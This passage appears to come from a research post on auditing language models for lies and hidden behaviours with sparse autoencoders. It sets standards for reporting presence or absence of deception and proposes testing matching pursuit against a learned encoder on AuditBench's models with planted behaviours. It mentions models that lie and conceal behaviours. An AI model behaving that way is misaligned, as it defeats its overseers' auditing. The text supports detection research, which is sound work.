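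If a case passes steps 3 to 5 and its label passes the blind test described above, it would support claims of presence, cause and reproducibility. A claim of absence should state the amount of text searched and the recall, as in "no confirmed case in a million tokens, at a recall of 0.8 on instructed lies and 0.5 on kinds of lie left out of the selection". Without a recall estimate, the auditor can report only that a particular latent did not activate.

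No published audit appears to have compared matching pursuit with a learned encoder. AuditBench would be a practical place to start because its models, its agent and the Llama SAEs are all public. Researchers could keep the dictionary, replace the encoder with matching pursuit, and count how often the agent finds the hidden behaviour with each method. Agents often fail to use good evidence, so researchers should also check directly how often each method's list of features points to the right behaviour.
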